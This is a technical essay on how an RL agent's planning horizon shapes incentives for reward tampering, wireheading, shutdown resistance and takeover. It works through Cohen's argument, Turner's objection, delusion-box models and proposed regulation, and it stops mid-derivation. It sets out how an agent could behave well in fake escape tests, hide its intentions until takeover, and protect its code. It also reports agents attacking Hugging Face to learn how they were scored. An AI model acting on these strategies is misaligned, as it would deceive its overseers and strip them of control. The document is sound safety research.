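| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Not directly |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Information is worth more when more future rewards count |
| 3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis | A stronger bias means that only a longer horizon makes testing worthwhile |
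| 4. Experiments cost it little | The cost has to be small relative to the rewards that count |
| 5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control | The gain must arrive early enough to count |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Not directly |

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess in the first few rounds what earns points, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. He thinks many difficult and valuable real-world tasks also require an agent to learn what earns reward during the task.

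He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the second assumption, but he doesn't consider this inevitable, because he has designed one that violates it. The assumption doesn't imply that the agent will test every hypothesis. A rational agent that cares only about its next five rewards won't test two hypotheses if one is a billion times likelier than the other.

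The third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game, and I get a reward when the computer registers a win", and the program could hardly test the second hypothesis by choosing chess moves. But an agent that works in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

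For AIXI, this bias depends on program length. Suppose AIXI considers only these two hypotheses, each corresponds to one program, and the proximal one's program is $b$ bits longer. AIXI then gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of $1/(1+2^b)$, which is 11% for a difference of 3 bits and about one in a billion for 30 bits. AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions more or less by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its planning formula accounts for what it will learn. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the reference machine used to measure program length.

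Under the fourth assumption, an agent that entertains both hypotheses will usually test them and find that the proximal hypothesis is right. The last two assumptions concern what the agent can do once it knows this. Holding up a sheet of paper for a moment is easy, but if the agent kept doing it, people would notice and switch it off. To get the maximum reward for a long time, it has to prevent people from intervening, which Cohen thinks would require taking over the world. He doubts that tamper-proof wiring would help much, since it would add little to a task that is already so hard. An agent that ignored everything after the next hour would have no reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, so it might tamper only in ways that take a few steps.

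The contest in the sixth assumption is over resources. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says the agent would benefit from using all the energy it can get to protect its reward, while people need some of that energy to grow food.

He doesn't expect other AI systems to prevent a takeover if they also maximize reward. A more advanced agent could offer them the maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. The appeal of this offer also depends on their horizons. A system that counts only the next hour's rewards would not value any that came later, but the agent could still persuade it with an immediate reward.

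### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step by honest work and gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1. If that hypothesis is right, controlling the camera would earn 0.95 per step. If it is wrong, controlling the camera would earn nothing, because the agent would be neglecting the world. Without testing the hypothesis, the agent expects only $0.1\times0.95=0.095$ per step from controlling the camera, so it works honestly.

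Now suppose that a test can settle the question at a cost of 1 unit of reward. If the distal hypothesis turns out to be right, the agent goes back to work and has lost 1 unit. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent gains an extra 0.05 at every later step. The test therefore raises its expected reward by $0.1\times0.05=0.005$ per step. An agent that counts $m$ steps after the test gains by testing when

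$$0.005\,m>1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad m>200$$

In general, a test that gives up $c$ reward is worthwhile when $m>c/(pg)$, where $p$ is the probability of the proximal hypothesis and $g$ is the extra reward per step if it is right. With a geometric discount factor $\gamma$, the condition is $pg\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)>c$, which in this example requires $\gamma$ to be above 0.995. In the table, $g$ is fixed at 0.05 per step.

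| Probability of the proximal hypothesis | Cost of the test | Test pays if m is above | Test pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 0.9950 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9995 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 20 billion | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last row has the same odds as Cohen's example. At one step per second, the agent would have to look more than 600 years ahead to gain from the test, so an agent that counts only five rewards has no reason to give up reward for it.

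Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't take control of its reward in the way he describes. He explains this through the fourth assumption, since experiments take up a larger share of the time that such an agent cares about. But this protection depends on how much reward a test sacrifices. In the second row of the table, an agent that counts five rewards and assigns the proximal hypothesis a 10% probability will give up as much as 0.025 in reward to run a test. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find tests that sacrifice little reward.

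The agent may also learn the answer without looking for it. If someone accidentally leaves a calendar in front of the camera, the reward changes, and an agent with any horizon can draw the right conclusion. A short horizon reduces the incentive to seek this information, but the agent can still use what it happens to learn.

The example assumes that the agent can control the camera as soon as it knows that this would work. If it first needs a 100-step takeover that earns no reward, learning that the proximal hypothesis is true increases its expected total reward by $0.95(m-100)-0.9m$. The agent has a 10% chance of this gain and gives up 1 unit of reward to run the test, so testing is worthwhile only if $m$ is above 2,100. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps would test if it could take control immediately, but not if it needed the takeover. People can therefore discourage testing by making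 control of the reward slow to achieve, even if the test sacrifices little reward.

They could also try to make the proximal hypothesis less plausible. A Hear This Idea host suggests holding up misleading sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that these cases don't count. Cohen imagines a button that operators press to mark a reward as wrong. The proximal hypothesis would still fit if it were modified so that the reward equals the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. This change makes the proximal hypothesis a little more complex but leaves the distal hypothesis the same. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such exceptions could lead an agent to disregard the proximal hypothesis altogether.

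For AIXI, if a test loses 1 unit of reward and the gain is 0.05 per step, the formula gives a required horizon of $20\,(1+2^b)$ steps, so each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles it. If the proximal hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the distal one, a test is worthwhile only for horizons beyond 20,500 steps. A designer could therefore combine a modest bias with a modest horizon to remove an incentive that neither would remove alone. This works only if the agent never gets the information without choosing to test, since a single accidental test can refute the distal hypothesis however strongly the agent favoured it.

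### Why the agent keeps reducing small risks

An agent that has secured the maximum reward can still have a reason to acquire resources, because they may make that reward more secure. When an interviewer suggests that the agent could seal off its surroundings and hold up pieces of paper, Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came. If the agent can raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will do so.

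The value of this improvement depends on the period over which the agent counts reward. If a failure would eliminate all the agent's reward for that period, and the improvement prevents this with a probability of $9\times10^{-7}$, the agent would give up that share of the period's total reward to get it.

| Period that counts | Most the agent would give up |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.003 seconds of maximum reward |
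| 1 day | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 year | 28 seconds |
| 1 million years | 329 days |

The table overstates the incentive for short periods, because a comet is much less likely to arrive in the next hour than in the next million years. The agent therefore has less risk to guard against over a short period.

Often the agent would not have to give up anything to protect its reward. People see using energy as a drawback, but Cohen says it's unclear how to build this view into an agent that picks actions only to maximize reward. If its reward is already at the maximum, the agent does better to use spare energy for protection than to leave it unused. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he adds that the probability of an interruption never reaches zero and that more energy can always reduce it further.

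Discounting and a hard cut-off lead to different behaviour here, as they do for takeovers that require no sacrifice. An agent with any discount factor above 0 would build a defence against a comet due in a hundred years if doing so didn't reduce its earlier reward, whereas an agent with a one-hour cut-off is indifferent to the comet.

For the same reason, a far-sighted agent wouldn't just set the reward register in its memory to the maximum. That would bring a high reward at once, but the agent would expect people to switch it off the next day. It would therefore either first make sure that people couldn't intervene or avoid any tampering they could detect. Cohen thinks such an agent is unlikely to give a warning by tampering on a small scale, since anything that looks bad leads to a shutdown.

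### Do trained agents aim at reward?

The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximize reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his view, reward changes the agent during training by strengthening whatever led to it, and the agent does not necessarily want reward.

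Turner gives the example of an AI that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens the habits that led the AI to put the trash in the can. Later the AI realises that it could press the button itself. According to Turner, it has no reason to do so, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about the button. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the AI into an agent that presses buttons instead of putting away trash.

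Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms arrive at the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these guarantees hold only if the algorithm takes account of every state, including remote ones. Under such an algorithm, a person who had never tried cocaine would travel across the world for it because it would be extremely rewarding. Real agents don't explore every option, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

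Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce reward optimizers. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people don't mainly aim to have as many descendants as possible.

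Cohen gives several replies in the Hear This Idea interview. One is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. Another makes the same argument without the word "reward". An agent that plays a series of new games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, and the agent can interfere with the channel.

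Cohen accepts that some trained agents won't behave this way. Someone might say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, not to get reward. Cohen would say the program is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess. He considers the two descriptions equivalent, but prefers his own because it makes clear that the program needs an enormous bias towards one hypothesis. In his terms, Turner's trash-collecting AI violates the third assumption.

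Cohen points out that evolution is slow and learns only from what actually happens. It has had little time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A learning algorithm that includes a world-model can test policies in imagined situations and correct those that would earn less reward there. He therefore expects future algorithms to eliminate such policies much faster than evolution has.

Turner and Cohen disagree less than it first seems, because they have different agents in mind. In a note added in 2023, Turner says that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and don't build a world-model to plan with. Cohen's reply about evolution relies on a world-model. Turner thinks his main lessons extend further, but says he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. That gap is important because his trash-collecting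 AI had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

Turner is right that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained agent wants reward. Cohen's replies are strongest for agents that have to find out what counts as success while they work, and weakest for agents that finish training with one fixed task. Even if great success requires trying, as he claims, the agent could be trying to complete the task or to get the reward. If the two always go together in training, an agent that aims at either will do equally well.

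Recent AI systems sometimes show a close interest in how they are graded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their test was scored. An agent may care about its score only because it wants to pass, so such behaviour doesn't show that it values reward for its own sake. But an agent that wants a high score for any reason has some incentive to control the scoring.

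A far-sighted agent might also take over the reward button without wanting reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. This incentive is instrumental, like those in the earlier sections. An AI that cares about trash ten years from now has a reason to stop people from training it to care about something else, while one that cares only about the next piece of trash has hardly any.

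Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward and writes that, unless the reward is something like a constant, it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever". Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward. "Always" is too strong, because an AIXI with a short enough horizon, or one whose starting beliefs give a takeover little chance of success, may have no incentive to attempt it. Turner also considers AIXI's behaviour irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as the method improves.

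### The 2025 restatement

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. It compares such a system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand without doing the tricks.

Bengio and colleagues argue that even if careful oversight during training gives an AI no opportunity to tamper with its reward, it can still work out later what its past rewards had in common. Whatever the task was, each success ended with a high value in a certain memory location. They call tampering the "uniquely correct" way to generalize from this experience, since it would bring the maximum reward at every step, including steps where the AI can't satisfy any human request. They add that a trained agent may keep acting to obtain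 the rewards it anticipates even if none arrive after training.

They also argue that the AI would have to wait until it had a workable plan for a takeover, because people would stop the tampering if they discovered it. Until then it would need to preserve itself, gain power and hide its intentions. It might do its ordinary work only to avoid suspicion, because the reward after a takeover would be so much greater.

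This account relies on a very long horizon. Bengio and colleagues say that training maximizes the sum of rewards "from now to the end of times", although elsewhere they note that systems are typically trained on discounted rewards. Discounting greatly affects how the AI would behave before a takeover. If the takeover is 500 steps away, an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ puts less than 1% of its weight on rewards after that point, so it has a strong reason to do its ordinary work well for the rewards that work earns. With $\gamma=0.9999$, about 95% of the weight is on rewards after the takeover.

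The phrase "uniquely correct" therefore applies to an agent that maximizes reward over a long enough period. It also depends on the assumption that the agent generalizes towards reward, which Turner disputes. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced AI systems showed weak forms of reward tampering in artificial scenarios. These experiments are evidence that such systems can tamper, but not that they would plan a takeover to continue tampering.

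Their paper lists several ways to reduce the danger, including limiting how far ahead an AI can plan. Its main proposal is a system that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals of its own.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and production controls.

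In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and favor those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. His main example is reinforcement learners with long horizons. He believes that harmless and even magnificent agents of this kind are possible in theory, but that nobody yet knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't.

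The case for banning far-sighted agents rather than requiring tests also depends on the horizon, because tests are least reliable for these agents. Testers can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed. If they give it a fake one, an agent that realises it is fake will behave well so that people deploy it. Cohen warns that such tests could work for years on the best available agents and then fail as soon as an agent recognises them. An agent that behaves well in a test to gain something after deployment gives up an immediate advantage for a later one, which a myopic agent has little reason to do.

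Regulators would have to decide which agents are too capable. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating the computing power required to train an agent with them. Systems below that level would be exempt, and he would relax the rules as the science improved. He concedes that the ban would also stop some harmless projects. He mentions two smaller steps, export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

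He would also exempt systems that only imitate people, since no human has ever taken over the world and an accurate imitation wouldn't either. However, Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, warn in their 2025 paper that a system trained on human writing could pick up human goals such as self-preservation, and that many fast copies working together could achieve far more than the people they imitate.

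The definition does not specify how long a "long time horizon" is. The threshold model gives no single safe length, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps or days would have to change as agents became faster.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares the concern about long-term planners but objects to using training compute to identify them. Much of an agent's ability to plan can come from computation it does after training, while working on a task. He argues that measuring this computation as well wouldn't solve the problem, because agents can store and reuse results, run in parallel or continue to learn.

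Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry a very low risk, regulators may allow $T$. An agent that reaches its limit must stop or continue under human supervision. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit itself, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as operating a device, and not internal reasoning steps. For several cooperating agents, the limit would apply to their combined actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to work together without communicating.

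A limit on how many actions an agent may take before someone checks on it differs from a short horizon, which restricts which later rewards the agent cares about. An agent limited to 20 actions at a time can still have a plan that needs 100 and spread it over five approved runs, each of which might look harmless to the person checking it. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either completes its goal in time or shuts down. That would make it more like an episodic agent, if it also gave no weight to anything after the run.

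Extending the limit one step at a time may also fail to reveal that an agent is planning a takeover. If a takeover needs 100 actions, the agent has no reason to reveal its plan in runs of 99. Osogami himself notes that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date. Safe behavior at a limit of $T-1$ is good evidence about accidents that become gradually more likely as runs get longer, but poor evidence about whether an agent is waiting until it has enough time to succeed.

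## Harm that pays off within a short horizon

The argument for banning capable long-term planners assumes that taking control of the reward is slow. In the threshold model, a shorter delay lowers the horizon at which tampering becomes worthwhile. If the higher reward starts at once, even an agent that counts only a single step gains from tampering. A short horizon also creates its own danger, because the agent gives little weight to damage that arrives late.

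### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents modelled on AIXI that can control their own inputs. They place a device called the *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The box runs the program on the environment's output, and the agent perceives the result. The box represents any shortcut that lets an agent control its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

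Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. The agents differ only in what they value and in which future steps they count.

| Agent | What it values | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 | The next m, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, which can happen once | All, each step of delay halving the weight | Yes |
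| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | The next m, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Only the step m ahead | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learning agent can program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

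$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This threshold is 67% for $\bar r=0.5$ and 91% for $\bar r=0.9$. It doesn't depend on the horizon $m$, because the tampered reward arrives in the same step as the tampering. A longer horizon multiplies the value of both options equally.

The horizon can still affect how the agent learns about the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident. A short-sighted agent has less reason to explore, as in the calculation of when a test is worthwhile, but it may discover the box by accident.

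For the goal-seeking agent, impatience makes the box more attractive. Suppose it needs $l$ steps to reach its goal honestly, but only $o$ steps to feed itself observations that look like success. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it uses the box if

$$P>\gamma^{\,l-o}$$

Ring and Orseau use $\gamma=0.5$. At that discount factor, an agent that needs 10 steps to succeed honestly and 3 to fake it will cheat if it thinks the box has more than about a 0.8% chance of existing. The threshold would be 48% at $\gamma=0.9$ and 93% at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that discounts steeply will try an unlikely shortcut because it gives so little weight to the later reward from succeeding honestly.

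The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output a sequence that the agent can predict perfectly. It can do this before it understands the outside world, because it makes fewer errors learning that some kind of box exists than learning exactly which environment lies behind the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

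That recommendation seems weak. The agent's values protect it, but they don't include human welfare or completing any task. The agent may also have shortcuts of its own. In the software experiments of *AIXIjs*, two agents that sought unpredictable inputs got stuck at a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third, which sought the information it expected to gain about its environment, explored normally.

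### A tampering opportunity six steps away

*AIXIjs* also includes a small demonstration of reward tampering. An approximate version of AIXI plans six steps ahead as it searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$.

The agent at first searches for the dispenser, as its designer intended. Once it is within six steps of the self-modification tile, it abandons the search and heads for the tile. After it reaches the tile, every action brings the same enormous reward, so it has no reason to do anything useful.

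The agent's earlier good behaviour was evidence only of how it acts when it is more than six steps from the tile. A three-step horizon would have delayed the tampering, but would not have prevented it if the search had later brought the agent within three steps of the tile.

The size of the reward matters too. If tampering brought only 1 unit per step, an agent that already earned 0.9 per step and counted six steps wouldn't give up one step's reward to reach the tile, since it would get 5 units instead of 5.4. An agent that was still searching and earning nothing would go to the tile.

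The demonstration uses a single environment that its author designed to contain such an opportunity, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often these opportunities would arise. An episodic agent that talks to its operator might have an equally quick opportunity, such as persuading the operator to give it a high reward before the episode ends. In their investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to learn how their evaluation was scored, but this finding does not show how far ahead the agents were looking.

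### From tampering to survival

Nothing in the maze can undo the tampering, so the agent has no reason to defend it. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can read and overwrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement learning agent with a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

In the simplified case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to return a reward of 0. While its code is intact, the original agent can set the box to return 1, so its reward is at the maximum exactly when its code has survived. An agent that values only the survival of its code counts the same future steps, so the two agents have the same best policy.

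The horizon affects behaviour here, as it did with shutdown. Short-sighted and far-sighted agents both use the box, but short-sighted agents make less effort to protect their code in advance.

The reinforcement learning agent is also well placed to defend itself, because it has to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they cannot see threats while they use the box.

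A goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it uses the box. But each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so seven steps of preparation would leave less than 1% of that value. It would prepare for that long only if it were almost certain to fail otherwise. The prediction-seeking agent's problem is that it must watch the outside world to stay safe and will mispredict some of what it sees.

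The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs to keep choosing informative actions. It doesn't become a pure survival agent, though, because staying intact doesn't by itself give it new information.

A pure survival agent may stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes safe. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments about special cases.

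### Disregard of later damage

Consider an act that gains the agent 0.1 now but ends a stream of 0.9 reward per step from step 50 onward. With geometric discounting, the lost stream has a present value of

$$0.9\,\frac{\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.046, so the agent performs the act. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 54, so the agent refuses. The choice changes at $\gamma\approx0.912$. Over 1,000 steps, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gives up 855 units of reward for a gain of 0.1.

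The same formula gives the value the agent loses from a shutdown 50 steps away. The low discount factor that makes the agent accept a distant shutdown also makes it accept destroying whatever its later reward depends on.

A hard cut-off can make the agent even more reckless. An agent that counts 50 steps or fewer, including the present one, gives the later loss no weight and will accept it for any gain, however small. If its window moves forward with each step, the agent may soon prefer to undo the choice. One step after the act, a 50-step window includes the first lost reward of 0.9, and the agent would give up some reward to reverse the damage if it still could.

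Economists have studied a similar problem with natural resources. Suppose a fish stock grows by 5% per step if left alone. Waiting one step turns a catch worth 1 into one worth 1.05, which has a present value of 0.945 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.04 at $\gamma=0.99$. The agent with $\gamma=0.9$ therefore catches all the fish at once, while the agent with $\gamma=0.99$ waits. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) finds that, in a case where the benefit isn't proportional to the harvest, extinction is optimal if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only when the initial stock is small.

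A designer could try to offset the agent's discounting with a penalty for failure. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) analyses a system that can fall off a shelf and finds that the penalty needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the time it takes to fail. In the step-by-step model, if an act gains 0.1 now and leads to a one-time penalty after $T$ steps, the penalty must exceed $0.1/\gamma^T$ to deter the agent. The table lists this minimum for cases where the failure does not otherwise reduce the agent's reward.

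| Discount factor γ | Failure after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 19 | 3,765 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step. If an unsafe act leads to such a state within $H$ steps and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty $C$ above $\gamma^{-H}-1$ makes the unsafe act worse than acting safely, even if the agent would earn 1 per step before the failure and safe behavior would earn 0 forever. For $H=50$, this threshold is about 193 per step at $\gamma=0.9$, but only 0.65 at $\gamma=0.99$.

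A designer who knows how long failures take can therefore choose a large enough penalty for any positive $\gamma$, but no penalty works if it arrives after a hard cut-off. The penalty is also part of the reward signal, so an agent with a delusion box could replace it with a reward of 1. Even an agent that gave the penalty little weight at first would have a strong reason to tamper with it, or to be shut down, as the failure approached.

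A farsighted agent avoids the harmful action in these examples because the damage would reduce its own later reward. If the harm fell only on people and left the agent's reward unchanged, the agent would take the action at any $\gamma$. Shortening a long horizon may therefore make an agent more careless with things its reward depends on before it removes the agent's incentive to take over. Which effect comes first depends on how quickly the agent could take over and how soon its mistakes would reduce its reward.

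### Judging the future by the current reward function

Another remedy leaves the horizon unchanged and changes how the agent evaluates later events. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own utility function, which assigns a value to each history. Its example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by submitting a command instead of a move.

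Whether the agent replaces its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, so it makes the replacement and obtains the highest possible value. An *ignorant* agent uses its current function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change its later actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself and might do so by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current function but foresees the change in its behaviour. It keeps that function because a successor that was satisfied with any outcome would win fewer games.

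Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless self-modifications for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. This protection therefore holds for long horizons as well as short ones, but it requires some foresight. At $\gamma=0$, the agent gives no weight to what its successor will do, so it becomes as indifferent to self-modification as the ignorant agent.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this approach *current-reward-function optimization*. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ the reward it gives to state $S_t$. At step $k$, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below, while the modified agent uses the second:

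$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Changing a later $\Theta_t$ no longer changes the agent's score for any particular future. But it may still change what the agent does later, and there are two ways to handle this. The paper compares them in a small grid where the agent should collect diamonds. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and walking past the user corrects the mistake. Other tiles let the agent itself change the rewards.

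| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Counts the rewards it will receive under later reward functions | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Current function, effects of changes considered | Foresees that a later function would guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, effects of changes ignored | Plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

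The second agent preserves its reward function even though the function is wrong. The third has no incentive to prevent or cause changes to its reward function, which makes it easier to correct but less protected against accidental changes. These results depend on assumptions about how the reward function affects the world. For example, if others could read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

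Current-function agents can still be reckless. One that discounts at $\gamma=0.9$ will accept losing a reward stream after 50 steps in exchange for a gain of 0.1 now. A far-sighted current-function agent may also gain from acquiring resources.

The approach also doesn't remove the incentive to use a delusion box. The chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the program that displays the board. In another of the paper's grids, an agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera, so that its unchanged reward function computes the reward from a false image.

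One proposal is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. An agent that remembers attaching the pictures could then still know that no diamonds are there. The proposal requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal how the task is really going. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests treating the reward as evidence about what to value, and restricting the agent's actions according to its beliefs. This restriction doesn't require a list of forbidden forms of tampering.

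*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the tampering problem solved in principle for agents that apply a utility function to their observations instead of maximizing a reward signal. But it warns that the problem could return if the agent had to learn to recognise what it values. Recognition that works well on ordinary inputs may fail on the unusual ones that a powerful optimizer finds.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by current values into a training method. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of reward and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

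They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. Ordinary learners exploited the flawed rewards, while agents trained with the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Much of the protection came from the initial reward model. Agents trained with that model frozen matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the model contained errors.

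The check also had to cover more than one training update. Comparing an agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent exploitation, because the agent's behaviour changed only once its value estimates were already higher for the exploit. Training the temporary copies for longer showed how the new experience would eventually change the agent's behaviour.

The method depends on starting with examples that contain no exploitation. If the agent has already learned to value a flawed reward, such as the speed boosts in a boat-racing game, the check will let the agent collect them forever. In a gardening task, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method prevented the agent from using the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

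## What a shorter horizon costs in capability

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't require a correct reward function or examples free of exploitation, but it makes the agent pass up useful projects along with harmful ones. The loss has a provable limit if people score the agent's performance by discounted reward, but if they score it by total reward over its lifetime, a short-sighted agent can lose all the available reward.

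### The most that a cut-off can lose

Suppose people score an agent by discounted reward, with every reward between 0 and 1, but the agent plans as if nothing after the first $h$ steps mattered. The normalized value of any policy has a part $A$, which comes from the first $h$ steps, and a part $B$, which comes from all later steps. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_h$ is the one the agent picks, the loss is

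$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_h}=\big[A(\pi^*)-A(\pi_h)\big]+\big[B(\pi^*)-B(\pi_h)\big]\le\gamma^h$$

The first bracket is at most zero because $\pi_h$ maximizes $A$. The second is at most $\gamma^h$, the share of the total weight that falls after step $h$.

| Discount factor used for scoring | Largest loss, h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 100 | h = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | Almost nothing |
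| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

An agent can lose the full $\gamma^h$, which is all the weight after step $h$. For example, two plans might both give zero reward for $h$ steps, after which one gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other still gives zero. The agent sees no difference between them, so it may choose the second.

The percentages in the table are shares of a perfect score, a reward of 1 at every step, which few environments allow. If the best policy is worth only 0.3, a possible loss of 37% is more than its entire value, so the agent could lose all of it.

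### Replanning at every step

The derivation above assumes that the agent makes one plan and follows it, whereas an agent with a moving window plans again at every step. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) proves that the errors from these repeated plans don't add up. If rewards are never negative, the loss is still at most $\gamma^h$ of normalized value.

To see why, let $V_h(s)$ be the most discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect in $h$ steps from state $s$. The agent's first action earns $r$ and leads to a state $s'$ with $h-1$ steps of the plan left, so

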